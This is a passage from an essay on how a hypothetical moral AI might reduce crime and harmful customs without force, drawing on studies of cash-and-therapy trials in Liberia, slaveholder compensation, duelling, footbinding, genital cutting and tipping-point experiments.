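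*Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) reports on a trial in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, that recruited 999 men involved in crime and violence. Their average age was 25. A lottery offered some of the men eight weeks of group therapy, in which they practised controlling their anger, planning ahead and living as ordinary members of society. Most of the group leaders were former fighters or criminals themselves. A second lottery gave some men $200, which they could keep however they behaved, so it was not a payment for stopping. The two lotteries created four groups: therapy, cash, both and neither.

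The researchers combined theft, fighting, drug selling, weapon carrying and similar conduct into one index. The table shows how far each group differed from the men who got neither, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the men varied. Negative numbers mean less crime and violence.

| Group | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy only | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
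| Cash only | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| Therapy and cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

None of the results for cash alone is statistically significant, and the ten-year result for therapy alone just misses the usual threshold. After ten years, men who had neither treatment reported 1.8 thefts or robberies every two weeks, and men in either therapy group reported about half as many. Nearly all the improvement came from the quarter of men who were most criminal and violent at the start. Abuse of partners hardly changed in any group.

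The men reported their own conduct, and those who had been through therapy might have been more inclined to hide their crimes. After the first year, Liberian researchers checked for this by spending several days getting to know a sample of the men, and found no clear sign of it.

Cash may have helped the therapy's effects last through the first year. Most recipients started small businesses, which usually failed within months. Blattman and his co-authors think the money gave the men time to practise their new habits while they could still afford food and decent clothes. After ten years, the gap between therapy alone and therapy with cash was too small to distinguish from chance. Therapy and cash together cost $530 a man, which is very cheap for such a large fall in robberies, but many of the men went on stealing. To reduce violence, an AI would probably do better to spend money helping people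 change than paying them to behave well.

### Britain's payment to slaveholders

The most famous payment to wrongdoers, Britain's compensation of slaveholders, came with a ban on slavery. Under the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833, the government paid slaveholders £20 million, or 40% of its spending that year, and paid the people they had enslaved nothing (Baker, 2024, *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*). *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) reports that more than 800,000 people were freed, so the government paid about £25 for each. According to a case study for REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, 46,000 slaveholders received awards. The government borrowed the money, and the campaign group Tax Justice Network (2020) cites the Treasury as saying that taxpayers finished repaying the debt only in 2015.

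Parliament paid slave owners so that they would resist abolition less, but no owner could turn down the money and keep his slaves. If it had offered £25 for each slave without a ban, owners who expected to make more than that from a slave's work would have refused. As others accepted and sugar became scarcer, the remaining owners would have had even more reason to refuse. Compensated emancipation is therefore evidence that money can make a ban easier to pass, but only weak evidence that money could replace one.

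It is also unclear how much the money was needed. Anson and Bennett describe it as part of the compromise that helped secure abolition. But Baker's account suggests that the slaveholders were already losing. Electoral reform in 1832 had abolished most of the seats they used to fill with allies, and voters had elected more than 200 candidates who had pledged immediate abolition. About 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica had revolted the previous winter. Parliament might have ended slavery a few years later without paying. If the £20 million brought abolition forward by three years, it cost little more than £8 per person for each year of freedom.

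The Act immediately freed only children under six. It made everyone else work unpaid for their former owners as "apprentices" for up to six years, though the system ended in 1838. The owners thus received labour as well as money, so the enslaved themselves provided part of the compensation for their own release.

### Payments that attract new wrongdoers

Once people know that the AI pays wrongdoers to stop, some may become wrongdoers to get paid. Ord gives the example of someone who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat, hoping others will pay him to stop. Threats are a worse problem. If the visitor gives grain for every spring without a sacrifice, a neighbouring village that has never sacrificed anyone could threaten to start unless it gets grain too.

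Ord replies that people would stop making such offers if they believed the offers were making things worse. That is a reasonable prediction about a careful buyer, but much harm could happen before the buyer noticed. An AI that cares about victims would also find it hard to stop making offers while a village was preparing to kill a child, and anyone who knew that could exploit it.

One remedy is to pay only people who were already doing wrong before the offer became known. Scarcity can also keep people from starting in order to be paid. A Ugandan farmer cannot quickly grow an old forest in order to threaten it, and British planters could not legally import more slaves to claim more compensation, because Parliament had banned the slave trade in 1807. But that ban relied on force. With a cut-off date, the AI could not pay people who started later, so it would have to persuade them or stop them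 some other way.

The AI could instead pay everyone who refrains from the wrong, including people who have never done it. If 100 of a district's 1,000 farmers trap birds, paying only the trappers $200 each costs $20,000 a year, and paying all the farmers costs $200,000. But when all the farmers are paid, nobody has a reason to start trapping in order to be paid to stop, and the AI doesn't need to know who would have stopped anyway. Few human reformers could afford this, but a very rich AI might.

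### Whether payment weakens moral motives

Money might also damage the motives that already keep people from doing wrong, an effect economists call crowding out. The best-known evidence comes from a study of fines. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) examined day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late. Six centres introduced a fine and four did not. Parents who faced a fine came late more often, and went on doing so after the centres dropped it (Fines and Fees Justice Center, *A Fine Is A Price*). The usual explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy.

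*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up with ten centres and a fine of 10 shekels, also found that parents were late more often when there was a fine. The increase was largest in families that had often been late before. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, described a similar situation to people in an online survey and found the opposite, with people expecting to be late less often if there was a fine. But people's predictions about their own behaviour are weaker evidence than the behaviour observed in Haifa.

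Some evidence suggests that payments can backfire too. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports an experiment with 513 American adults who were hesitant about vaccines. One in seven were willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine without being paid but declined when the researchers asked them to consider a payment. The mention of money also made people think the vaccine was less safe, so they may have taken the payment as a sign of danger.

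Studies of conservation payments are more reassuring. In *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues (2023) returned to the Ugandan villages six years after the last payment and let 753 landowners choose between packages of native tree seedlings and eucalyptus, which earns money sooner but harms the soil and groundwater. The average package was 61% native trees in villages that had been offered payments and 58% in the others, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025) pooled experiments with 2,894 people who use natural resources and found that, on average, conservation did not fall after payments ended. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* describes a similar shift in the wider research,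 from early studies that often found crowding out to later ones in which incentives often succeed.

A payment can weaken a moral motive only if someone already has one. Most people who eat chicken feel little guilt about it, so paying them to stop risks little. But most people refrain from violence without expecting anything in return. If the AI paid everyone for not hitting their neighbours, some might come to see non-violence as something they should be paid for. The conservation studies cannot rule this out, since cutting down one's own trees is much less serious than assault.

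### Rewarding wrongdoers

Even if payment works, it can seem unfair. In Monrovia, a robber could win $200 in the lottery while his law-abiding neighbour could not enter. Britain paid its slaveholders a fortune to give up people they had no right to own.

But a payment does not have to mean that the recipient deserves it. Parents who pay a ransom do not accept that the kidnapper has a right to the money. The victims have the strongest claim to decide whether to pay, and an enslaved woman might reasonably prefer freedom this year, with an undeserved £25 for her owner, to freedom in ten years without the payment. Parliament did not give the enslaved that choice. It also described the money as compensation for confiscated property, which accepted the owners' view that people could be property. A moral AI could pay the same sum and say plainly that it was buying the victims' safety.

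The AI could also pay the victims. Giving £25 to every enslaved person would have doubled Britain's bill, which might have been politically impossible in 1833, but a wealthy AI would not have that excuse. Paying everyone who refrains from the wrong would also answer the law-abiding neighbour's complaint, but a whole society would then receive money on the AI's conditions.

### When everyone depends on the AI's offers

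A Ugandan forest owner who turned down the $56 lost nothing, so the scheme made him a genuine offer. But Jayachandran and her colleagues found that owners in the villages with the scheme became stricter about letting others gather firewood on their land. The scheme therefore probably left some of their poorer neighbours, who owned no forest and got no offer, worse off.

On a larger scale, the same thing could happen to people who refuse. Suppose the AI pays $10,000 a year to every household in a town that gives up meat, and nearly all of them accept. Their extra spending on housing raises rents by $3,000 a year. A family that refuses is $3,000 a year poorer than if the AI had never come. The AI has threatened nobody, but its proposal no longer counts as an offer. It could fix this by giving every household $3,000 whatever they eat, and making only the other $7,000 conditional.

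Another problem is that people may come to depend on the payments. After ten years, families may have mortgages they can't pay without the AI's money. If the AI then adds another condition, such as giving up leather, it is threatening to take away an income they rely on. The original condition is not a new threat, because everyone knew about it from the start. The AI could avoid this problem by promising never to change the terms, or by paying each household a single lump sum. But after paying a lump sum, it would have nothing to withhold from people who went back to eating meat.

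The AI's wealth also limits what it may bargain with. People would give up a great deal to cure a sick child, but an AI that could provide the cure at almost no cost presumably ought to provide it anyway. If it provided the cure only to families that gave up meat, it would be threatening to withhold something it owed the child, and would be behaving much like Feinberg's millionaire. The same is true of food and shelter. The richer the AI is, the more it probably owes people unconditionally, so it may have to bargain mostly with luxuries, which people find easier to refuse.

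An offer can also be exploitative because it is too small. The Ugandan scheme paid owners about $0.20 for each tonne of carbon dioxide emissions it delayed, and the researchers' main estimate of the benefit was $1.11 per tonne, so the owners received less than a fifth of the value they created. A man who accepts a small sum to stop beating his wife cannot complain about the amount, because he had no right to beat her, but a farmer who sells trees to pay hospital bills or school fees has a much better complaint.

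An AI doesn't need to pay people as little as they will accept, but more generous payments will make people more dependent on them. When people would lose little by stopping, as is true of most people who eat meat, the AI can pay them much more than they lose without becoming their main source of income. A slaughterhouse worker would lose a whole wage, and replacing it year after year would make the worker entirely dependent on the AI. Offering the worker training and a job with another employer would be safer.

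## How duelling and footbinding ended

Paying people to stop a wrong makes sense when they gain from it. But some customs hurt nearly everyone who follows them, and people continue only because stopping alone would hurt them more. A father who hands over his daughter for sacrifice because he fears the other families needs assurance that enough of them will refuse when he does, not money.

A convention is a practice that each person follows because others do, and would drop if enough others dropped it. Driving on the left was a convention in Sweden until September 1967, when everyone switched to the right together. Even if every Swede had preferred the right, nobody could have started the change alone without risking a crash. The tipping point of a convention is the share of people who must change before the rest follow without further pressure.

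Duelling in Britain and footbinding in China both ended within a few decades, after critics had objected to them for centuries with little effect. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah discusses both in *The Honor Code* (2010), a book about moral revolutions, which are fast, society-wide changes in what people treat as acceptable or honourable. If a moral AI could start such changes, it might end some harmful customs quickly and with little effort. But scholars disagree about what caused these two changes, and governments also used some force in both cases.

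### Duelling and honour

An eighteenth-century British gentleman who received a serious insult was expected to issue a challenge, and the other man to accept it. Refusing could ruin a man's reputation and, if he was an army officer, his career. Defenders of the custom said it made gentlemen treat each other politely. Even prime ministers fought duels. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington fought Lord Winchilsea with pistols in a quarrel over Catholic emancipation, though neither man was hurt.

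Appiah points out that the moral case against duelling was long familiar. The churches condemned it, the law treated killing a man in a duel as murder, and anyone could see that the better shot was not always in the right. Gentlemen knew this and fought anyway, because they cared more about their honour. On Appiah's account, they stopped when duelling no longer brought them honour. The aristocracy was losing its standing, and businessmen and tradesmen had begun to fight duels too, so a duel no longer marked a man as a gentleman. Cartoonists in the popular press made duellists look absurd. By the middle of the nineteenth century, a man who issued a challenge risked seeming vulgar or comical.

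Hopster and colleagues think Appiah overlooked the role of pistols. Until the eighteenth century most duellists used swords, which aristocrats owned and had learned to use as boys. Pistols were easier for others to get and took much less practice, so middle-class men could duel on nearly equal terms.

Pistols also made duels less deadly. Early ones were inaccurate, and as they improved, duellists stood further apart and discouraged rifled barrels. Few men carried pistols, so they had to fetch them first, which gave them time to calm down and friends time to step in. Duellists could agree to stop after a fixed number of shots, and a man could prove his courage by standing still to be shot at and then firing into the air. These changes may have prolonged the custom by making duels easier to survive. Hopster and his co-authors think pistols mattered because they opened duelling to the people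 whose participation made it unfashionable, and don't claim that lower death rates ended it.

The historian Robert Shoemaker rejects the idea that duelling lost its prestige because middle-class men took it up. In his London records for 1660–1724 and 1775–1800, the vast majority of duellists in both periods were gentlemen, although the share of other men rose. He thinks ideals of manhood changed to favour self-control and sensitivity, and men found other ways to defend their names, such as lawsuits and statements in newspapers. His figures stop in 1800, decades before the custom ended, so they can't rule out a later influx of tradesmen. But newspapers and courts are a plausible part of the explanation, because they served as a substitute for the duel.

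Force also played some part. Juries had rarely convicted duellists of murder, so the law alone had deterred few of them. In 1843 an army officer killed his brother-in-law in a duel, and the government refused the widow a pension. The next year the army revised its Articles of War, the rules that governed soldiers' conduct, to threaten duelling officers with dismissal. The new articles also stated that honourable men could apologise for an insult and accept an apology. An officer who wanted to refuse a challenge could now point to his orders, and his fellow officers knew that everyone had the same orders. Only the threat of dismissal was coercive. The statement about apologies may also have helped, by telling officers what their colleagues would now accept. Duelling was already losing respect by then, so it is hard to say how much either part of the reform contributed.

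Appiah's account is only partly encouraging for a moral AI. It suggests that a custom can collapse without anyone discovering a new argument against it. But the end of duelling depended on snobbery, since gentlemen abandoned it partly because people of lower rank had adopted it. Nobody planned this, and an AI that tried to reproduce it by making a practice look low-class would be appealing to prejudice instead of giving people a good reason to stop.

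### Why no family stopped footbinding alone

Footbinding usually began when a girl was about five to eight years old. An older woman, most often her mother, bent the four smaller toes under the foot and wrapped it tightly, so that it grew into a bowed shape about four inches long. The first several years were extremely painful, some girls died of infections, and many women had difficulty walking for the rest of their lives. The custom lasted about a thousand years. China's Manchu rulers tried to ban it in the seventeenth century and failed.

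The political scientist Gerry Mackie argues in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) that footbinding was a convention of the marriage market. Parents believed that no respectable family would accept a daughter-in-law with natural feet. Some thought the custom useless but followed it so that their daughters could marry properly.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 families marry their children to one another, and each has one son and one daughter. Good marriages are worth 10 points to a family, and binding a daughter's feet subtracts 4 points for pain, illness and lost mobility. Families meet by chance, and two families agree to a marriage only if both bind or neither does.

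When all 100 families bind, each gets 10 − 4 = 6 points. A family that stops alone finds nobody to marry its children, so it gets nothing. If all of them stopped, each would get 10, but every family could know this and still go on binding.

If 30 of the other 99 families have already stopped binding, a family that joins them has a 30 in 99 chance of a match, worth 3.03 points on average. A family that binds has a 69 in 99 chance, worth 6.97 points, but it loses 4 points by binding, which leaves 2.97. Stopping is slightly better, and its advantage grows with each family that stops. If only 29 others had stopped, binding would still be better, so the tipping point is about 30 families.

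The first 30 would get only about 3 points each if the others were slow to follow, half what they had before. A pledge can protect them. Members of the Chinese societies promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so they could marry their children to one another instead of relying on chance meetings. Suppose 20 families pledge, and having fewer families to choose from reduces the value of a marriage from 10 points to 7. They are still better off than when they were binding, even if nobody else ever joins. Five families might have so little choice that a marriage was worth only 3 points, and their pledge would then fail.

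Members gain from every new recruit because their choice of marriage partners widens. They also gain from publicising the harm. If families come to believe that binding takes away 6 points instead of 4, a family in the old system gets only 4 points, and a smaller pledge group is enough to do better. The tipping point for families that meet by chance also falls, from about 30 to about 20. This is why Mackie thinks that education and pledges work best together. He warns that an education campaign may change nobody's behaviour until the convention collapses, so reformers should measure its progress by people's attitudes.

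### Pledges, bans and the figures from Tinghsien

Missionaries founded the first society against footbinding in 1874 and borrowed the pledge from American campaigners against alcohol. A national society followed in 1895, and one founded by Chinese reformers in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The campaigners explained that the rest of the world did not bind women's feet, described the medical harm, and collected pledges. Reformers also told the emperor that the custom shamed China before other nations, and Appiah particularly stresses this appeal to national honour. The government issued an edict against footbinding in 1902, and the new republic banned it in 1912.

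Mackie's best evidence that the custom ended quickly comes from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing. Researchers studied more than 500 families there in 1929, according to Cartwright (2017), in *Foot-Binding*. The share with bound feet was 99% among women born before 1890, 94% among those born around 1899, and zero among those born after 1919. (Families could still have bound the youngest girls later, but a girl born in 1920 was already past the usual age.)

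This was very fast for such an old custom, but the dates are a problem for Mackie's account. Girls born between 1899 and 1919 turned seven between 1906 and 1926, so much of the change in Tinghsien came after the ban of 1912. The figures therefore can't separate the effect of the pledges from the effect of the law. Mackie wrote in a later chapter, *Female Genital Cutting*, that footbinding had ended for the vast majority by 1911. That may be true of the cities, but it is wrong for the countryside. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) analysed interviews with thousands of elderly women from inland, mostly rural China. Most of these women were born between 1905 and 1942, and 57% of them had had their feet bound at some point.

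Mackie's better argument against crediting modernisation in general is that other marriage customs changed much more slowly than footbinding. A survey of Chinese cities found that parents arranged 54% of marriages between 1900 and 1938, and still arranged 20% in the early 1950s. If modernisation alone had ended footbinding, the practice should have declined at a similar pace.

### The value of girls' handwork

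In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue that footbinding ended because of changes in the work girls did. Village girls spun thread, wove cloth and made other goods by hand, and a girl who could hardly walk was easier to keep at the spinning wheel. When factories and imports made thread and cloth very cheap, this work lost its value, and families lost this reason to bind their daughters' feet.

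Bossen and Gates begin with the testimony of an eighty-year-old woman from Shaanxi province, whose mother bound her feet when she was seven and hit her when she cried. The mother then sat her down to spin cotton for neighbours, who paid in money or steamed bread. This fits Bossen and Gates's theory well, but the mother also told her that with big feet she would never find a husband's family, so her story supports Mackie's theory as much as theirs.

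Bossen and Gates rely mainly on statistical evidence. Footbinding declined at every site they studied as factory textiles arrived, including in Ding county (the modern name for Tinghsien). Lin, who reviewed the book, was convinced that the textiles were a cause of the decline, but noted that Bossen and Gates did not measure marriage prospects and so could not show whether marriage or handwork was the stronger motive. Lin also asks why some girls had their feet bound at four, when they were too young for handwork, and others at fifteen, when they had long since started it.

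The size of paid handwork's effect on footbinding is uncertain. Bossen and Gates calculated that the odds of footbinding were 2.1 times as high for girls who did paid handwork. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips used mostly the same interviews but adjusted for wealth, education, year of birth and other differences, and estimated that these girls were 1.24 times as likely to have bound feet across eleven inland provinces and only 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan. Having a mother with bound feet made more difference than paid handwork. Girls with bound feet also spun no more thread per day than other girls, which is surprising if parents bound their daughters' feet to make them work harder.

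The same study casts more doubt on the idea that bans ended footbinding. Girls who had heard of a ban were just as likely to have their feet bound as girls who had not. Many families unbound a daughter's feet to avoid a fine and bound them again when the inspectors left.

Earlier research on these women found that footbinding made no significant difference to whether they married or how well. Mackie's convention model can accommodate this because it depends on what parents believed, and most parents believed that binding improved a girl's marriage prospects. The women also grew up when the custom was already in decline and more families would accept natural feet, so their marriages are weak evidence of what would have happened to an unbound girl in 1880. The model has more trouble explaining why families stopped binding while many mothers still thought it improved a girl's chances, since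 that belief should have kept them binding.

*How moral progress happens* (rosehadshar, 2022), a blog post written after a week's study of this literature, concludes that the campaign probably ended footbinding in the cities years or even decades earlier, but that economic change would have ended it in the first half of the century anyway. This seems fair, since the campaign worked mainly through pamphlets and city meetings, and most of the village women couldn't read. Mackie thinks the economic account can complement his own. A family that no longer needs a daughter's spinning has less to lose by giving up footbinding, so fewer families have to give it up together. An AI could use both routes at once, by making the goods cheaply and helping families to coordinate.

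### Testing the model on genital cutting

Mackie wanted to understand footbinding mainly because he hoped to end female genital cutting, which injures girls for no medical benefit and can cause infection, infertility and death in childbirth. In many communities that practise it, parents say a girl must be cut to marry. In a 1980 survey of Somali university students, 60% of the women wanted to abolish the practice, but 66% planned to have their own daughters cut. Mackie took this as a sure sign that people were trapped in a bad convention.

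Mackie predicted that pledges would work against female genital cutting too, and in 1997 villagers in Malicounda, Senegal, who had never heard of his theory, tried something very similar. Women there had taken a course in health, literacy and problem-solving run by Tostan, a non-governmental organisation. At first they refused to discuss cutting. When they compared experiences, they found that they shared problems each had thought were hers alone. The village's imam ruled that religion did not require cutting and revealed that his own daughters were uncut. The village then publicly gave up the practice. In February 1998, representatives of 13 villages with 8,000 people made a joint declaration to end cutting, partly because people in one small village had realised they could not stop unless the relatives their children married stopped too. Mackie reports that Malicounda kept its commitment,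 but he relies on what villagers said and gives no medical count of girls cut afterwards.

In *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (2015), Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested the theory more directly in the Sudanese state of Gezira. They used essentially the model of the 100 families, which predicts that either nearly all or nearly none of the girls in a community will be cut, because any mixture is unstable.

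Parents may lie about cutting, so the researchers looked for a physical sign. In Gezira, families put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut and at no other time in her early childhood, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Girls are usually cut by the summer before they start school. Photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls starting school in 45 communities, and doctors asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local word for being cut.

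Only one community had a cutting rate of 100%, and none had a rate of zero. The others were spread smoothly in between, with no gap between high and low rates. Efferson and colleagues concluded that families that cut often live next door to families that don't.

A defender of Mackie could reply that each community might contain two separate marriage markets, one for each practice. The researchers tested this by giving 2,260 adults a computer task that measures how quickly they link drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two separate markets should have produced two clusters of attitudes, but the scores formed only one. This test is less certain than the one using photographs, because quick associations may not reflect what parents would demand of a bride. Together, the two results still make it very unlikely that a simple convention explains cutting in Gezira.

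Marriage may still matter, since some families in every community said they would refuse a match over cutting. According to a University of Zurich account of the study, a public declaration may attract only the families who were already inclined to stop. The rest may have private reasons for cutting that have little to do with their neighbours. The study did not test any programme, so it can't show whether declarations work.

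Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025), in *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*, surveyed 5,163 adults in a rural area where cutting had once been a condition of marriage. Only 6.3% said they wanted it for a daughter or daughter-in-law, and 90% thought their neighbours would disapprove of it. People were more likely to want it if their friends or people they admired did, which suggests that people influence one another. The researchers found almost no sign of a convention. But cutting had been illegal since 2005, so some people may have hidden their views, and support would also be low if a convention had already broken down. The slow decline is stronger evidence against Mackie's account, because a convention past its tipping point should collapse faster. In 2010, mothers in the same population reported that 87% of their married daughters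 aged 35 or over had been cut, compared with 53% of those under 25.

### How large a minority has to be

Experiments can measure tipping points more precisely than surveys. Centola, Becker and colleagues set up ten online groups of about 20 to 30 people for *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). In each round, a computer paired the players at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face. The players earned money if they both typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't, so each group soon settled on one name.

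The researchers then added players who always used a different name, whatever they lost by doing so. Nearly everyone else kept to the old name when these players made up less than about 25% of the group, but most switched when they made up 25% or more. Near the threshold, adding one more such player could be enough to make most of the others switch.

The 25% figure can't be assumed to apply to customs in general, because the players didn't care which name they used and lost only pennies by switching. In the example of the 100 families, the tipping point moved from 30 to 20 when people's view of the harm changed. The tipping point would be higher than 25% for a custom that people valued for its own sake, and there might be none if most of them would keep the custom whatever others did.

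In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) gave players reasons to prefer one option, then gradually changed those reasons so that the old norm became harmful. A model based on tipping points correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the norm. Many groups kept it, even when players chose the penalties for breaking it, because they set the penalties too high. Most groups abandoned it once the researchers helped them reach a shared understanding that change would benefit them. A moral AI could help people reach such an understanding without threatening anyone.

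### What an AI could add without force

People often don't know how many of their neighbours share their doubts. In Sudan, 87% of women aged 15 to 49 have undergone genital cutting, but 52% of women think the practice should stop, according to *The Saleema initiative in Sudan to abandon female genital mutilation*. An AI that people trusted could privately ask everyone in a town what they think and publish only the totals. A woman who had thought she was almost alone might then learn that half the town agreed with her.

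The AI would have to publish the totals even when they were discouraging. If 90% of a town sincerely supported a custom, the survey would give the doubters a reason to keep quiet. An AI that published only the helpful results would soon, and deservedly, lose people's trust.

The AI could also organise conditional pledges, which bind only if enough people join. Suppose it privately asks each of the 100 families how many others would have to stop before they would. The table gives their answers.

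| Smallest group the family would join | Families giving this answer | Families willing to join a group of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 12 | 20 |
| 40 | 25 | 45 |
| 60 | 40 | 85 |
| Would never stop | 15 | – |

On their own, none of these families would stop. The eight boldest would stop only in a group of ten, so they wait, and everyone else waits for them. Yet 85 families would stop if they could all do it together. The AI could keep the answers secret until it had found the largest group that met every member's condition, then tell those 85 families that the pledge was in force. No family would have to go first, and if too few signed, nobody would know who had been willing. The register would also reveal the problem that the Sudanese study raised. If most families answered that they would never stop, the AI would learn that the custom was not mainly a convention and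 that ending it would need another route.

Someone could still sign the promise and break it. This is harder to detect with cutting than with footbinding, because neighbours can't see whether a girl has been cut. If the practice is a true convention, this matters less than it seems, because a family gains nothing by continuing once most others have stopped.

That is not true when people are competing. For example, each of a country's hatcheries might agree to buy egg-sexing machines if all the others did. But each could then save money by secretly going back to killing chicks, even if every other hatchery kept its word. An agreement like this needs inspections and penalties, such as the deposits Ord suggested for moral trades.

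Pledges would probably do little to reduce meat eating directly. Mackie contrasts footbinding with bottle-feeding babies, which changes slowly because one family's choice does not depend on another's. Eating meat is mostly like bottle-feeding, since a person can become a vegetarian alone, even if some meals with others become awkward. Some violence is more like duelling. Young men in a gang may fight because each would lose face by backing down, and many might welcome a truce that let them all back down together. Domestic violence is less like duelling, because a man's choice to stop beating his wife does not depend on whether other husbands stop.

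### When social pressure becomes coercion

After Malicounda gave up cutting, its villagers said that anyone who broke the agreement would be identified and punished. A small village shows what Mill meant by the coercion of public opinion, because a family that depends on its neighbours for work, credit and marriages can't easily ignore them.

Families who took the Chinese pledge promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The first promise threatened nobody, but the second took away a match that another family might otherwise have had. Under the strict test for offers, members who announced this refusal in order to make other families change were making a mild threat, even though no family is entitled to a particular son-in-law.

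Families who refused to bind their daughters' feet had already faced the same threat under the custom, since they could expect no matches. A pledge therefore replaces one social pressure with another and, during the change, gives families who reject the custom a way to find matches. Mill's harm principle would allow some pressure here, since a parent who breaks a child's foot is plainly harming someone else. The pressure is then easier to justify, but it is still coercion, and a reformer who relies on it has not shown that force and threats are unnecessary.

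The promise about sons can also hurt the custom's victims. A girl whose mother bound her feet in 1890 could not undo the damage, and a successful pledge might have left her without a husband. Mackie describes a similar case in a village in northern Sudan, where families switched to a less severe form of genital cutting around 1969. A group of women who had undergone the harsher form stayed single while their younger sisters and cousins married. An AI could avoid this by drafting the pledge to cover only girls who were still too young for the custom when the pledge began.

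It could also ask members to promise only that they would welcome a daughter-in-law with natural feet, leaving them free to accept one with bound feet. This promise threatens nobody, but it protects members less well, because their sons might all marry women with bound feet and leave the members' daughters single. The promise would work best where men outnumbered women, as they did in China, because few families there could be selective about brides.

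A village can make life hard for a family that disagrees with it, but the family can usually move away. If an AI organised the same pressure in every town, the family would have nowhere to go. It would be safer for the AI to help willing families find one another, not reveal which families refused, and leave any disapproval to those families' neighbours.

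## Whether abundance would remove the motives for wrongdoing

Pledges and payments give people new reasons to stop doing wrong, but leave most of their other wants unchanged. Abundance is meant to satisfy those wants, as the visitor would by filling the farmers' granaries. A moral AI might do this for everyone by making food, housing, medicine and energy so cheap that nobody goes without them. How much wrongdoing this would end depends on how much of it happens because people lack things.

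### Hume and Marx on scarcity

David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined that nature gave everyone all they could want without any work. In such a world, he argued, nobody would ever have thought of justice. If someone took my coat, I could pick up another just as good, so there would be no point in calling the first one mine. People already treat air this way, because using a lot of it wrongs nobody. At the other extreme, Hume thought that the rules of property also lapse when people are desperate, as after a shipwreck.

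Hume used "justice" to mean mainly respect for property and promises, so his argument covers theft much better than violence. Breaking someone's arm injures them even when goods are plentiful. Hume did say that every other social virtue would flourish amid plenty, but he gave no argument for it. When he described the golden age of the poets, in which rivers ran with wine and milk, he counted the absence of cruelty and ambition as a further and greater blessing. He also treated a world of perfectly generous people as a separate thought experiment. The abundance argument still needs a reason to believe that plenty would make people kinder, which is not obvious.

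Karl Marx argued in *The German Ideology*, written with Friedrich Engels in the 1840s, that communism without highly developed industry would only spread poverty, and that the struggle for necessities would bring back "all the old filthy business". His argument implies that ending the old struggles requires plenty, but not that plenty would be enough. Marx also thought that satisfying one need leads people to form new ones. An AI could meet many of these new needs, but not a desire for things that nobody can make more of.

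### Goods that growth cannot supply

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" for something people value for the rank it gives them relative to others. Giving everyone more of such a good cannot satisfy everyone. Suppose 100 families each want one of the ten largest houses in town. If an AI doubles the size of every house, the 90 families without one of the ten largest will be as disappointed as before.

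Hirsch never defined "positional good" precisely. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that he meant any scarce good whose supply can't be increased much, if at all, without a loss of quality. Examples include status symbols, old paintings, beautiful landscapes, jobs at the top of an organisation, and undiscovered beaches, which lose that status once enough people find them. When too many people want such a good, they may crowd it until it is spoiled, bid up its price, or spend more and more years qualifying for it. If everyone competing for a fixed number of jobs studies for two extra years, they all lose that time and no more of them get a job.

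Hirsch was right that economic growth will not end this rivalry, but most of it wastes effort without wronging anyone. A family that loses an auction for a house has not been wronged. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods are limited but thinks Hirsch took the idea in a "needlessly gloomy direction". One reason for hope is that people can compete for rank in many ways. Robert Nozick suggested that envy would be less of a problem in a society whose members disagreed about which achievements mattered. In a town with a choir, a chess club and a football team, at least three people can each feel they are the best at something. This helps much less if everyone in the town cares mainly about who is richest.

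### Seven motives for wrongdoing

Whether plenty could prevent a wrong depends largely on why people do it. The table gives a rough classification.

| Motive | Example | What plenty could do |
|---|---|---|
| Need | A mother steals food for her children | Remove nearly all of it |
| Gain | A well-paid manager defrauds customers | Remove it for goods that become free, but not for scarce ones |
| Rank | A gang member attacks a rival to look fearless | Very little |
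| Anger and honour | A man stabs a friend who insulted him | Prevent some quarrels about money |
| Moral or ideological conviction | A priest kills a child because the gods demand it | Little, unless hardship supports the belief |
| Cruelty | A guard torments a prisoner for fun | Nothing directly |
| Convenience or indifference | A shopper buys chicken without thinking about the bird | Reduce the harm or increase it, depending on what becomes cheap |

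Need, unlike the desire for gain, has a limit. A hungry person stops stealing bread once they have enough to eat, but a manager who earns $500,000 may still want another million.

Many wrongs have several motives. A robber may want money, his friends' admiration and revenge on a shopkeeper who once threw him out. If he would rob the shop for the admiration alone, making him rich won't prevent the robbery. Motives can also change over time, as they did for Yudkowsky's aliens, who kept eating their children after food was no longer scarce.

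### Lottery winners and crime

In the United States, men in the poorest tenth are 60 times as likely as men in the richest tenth to receive a prison sentence within five years, and in Sweden they are 20 times as likely. If lack of money causes most of this difference, giving people money should prevent a great deal of crime. But some of the difference could have other causes, such as impulsiveness or drug addiction, which may make people less able to keep a job and also more likely to commit crimes.

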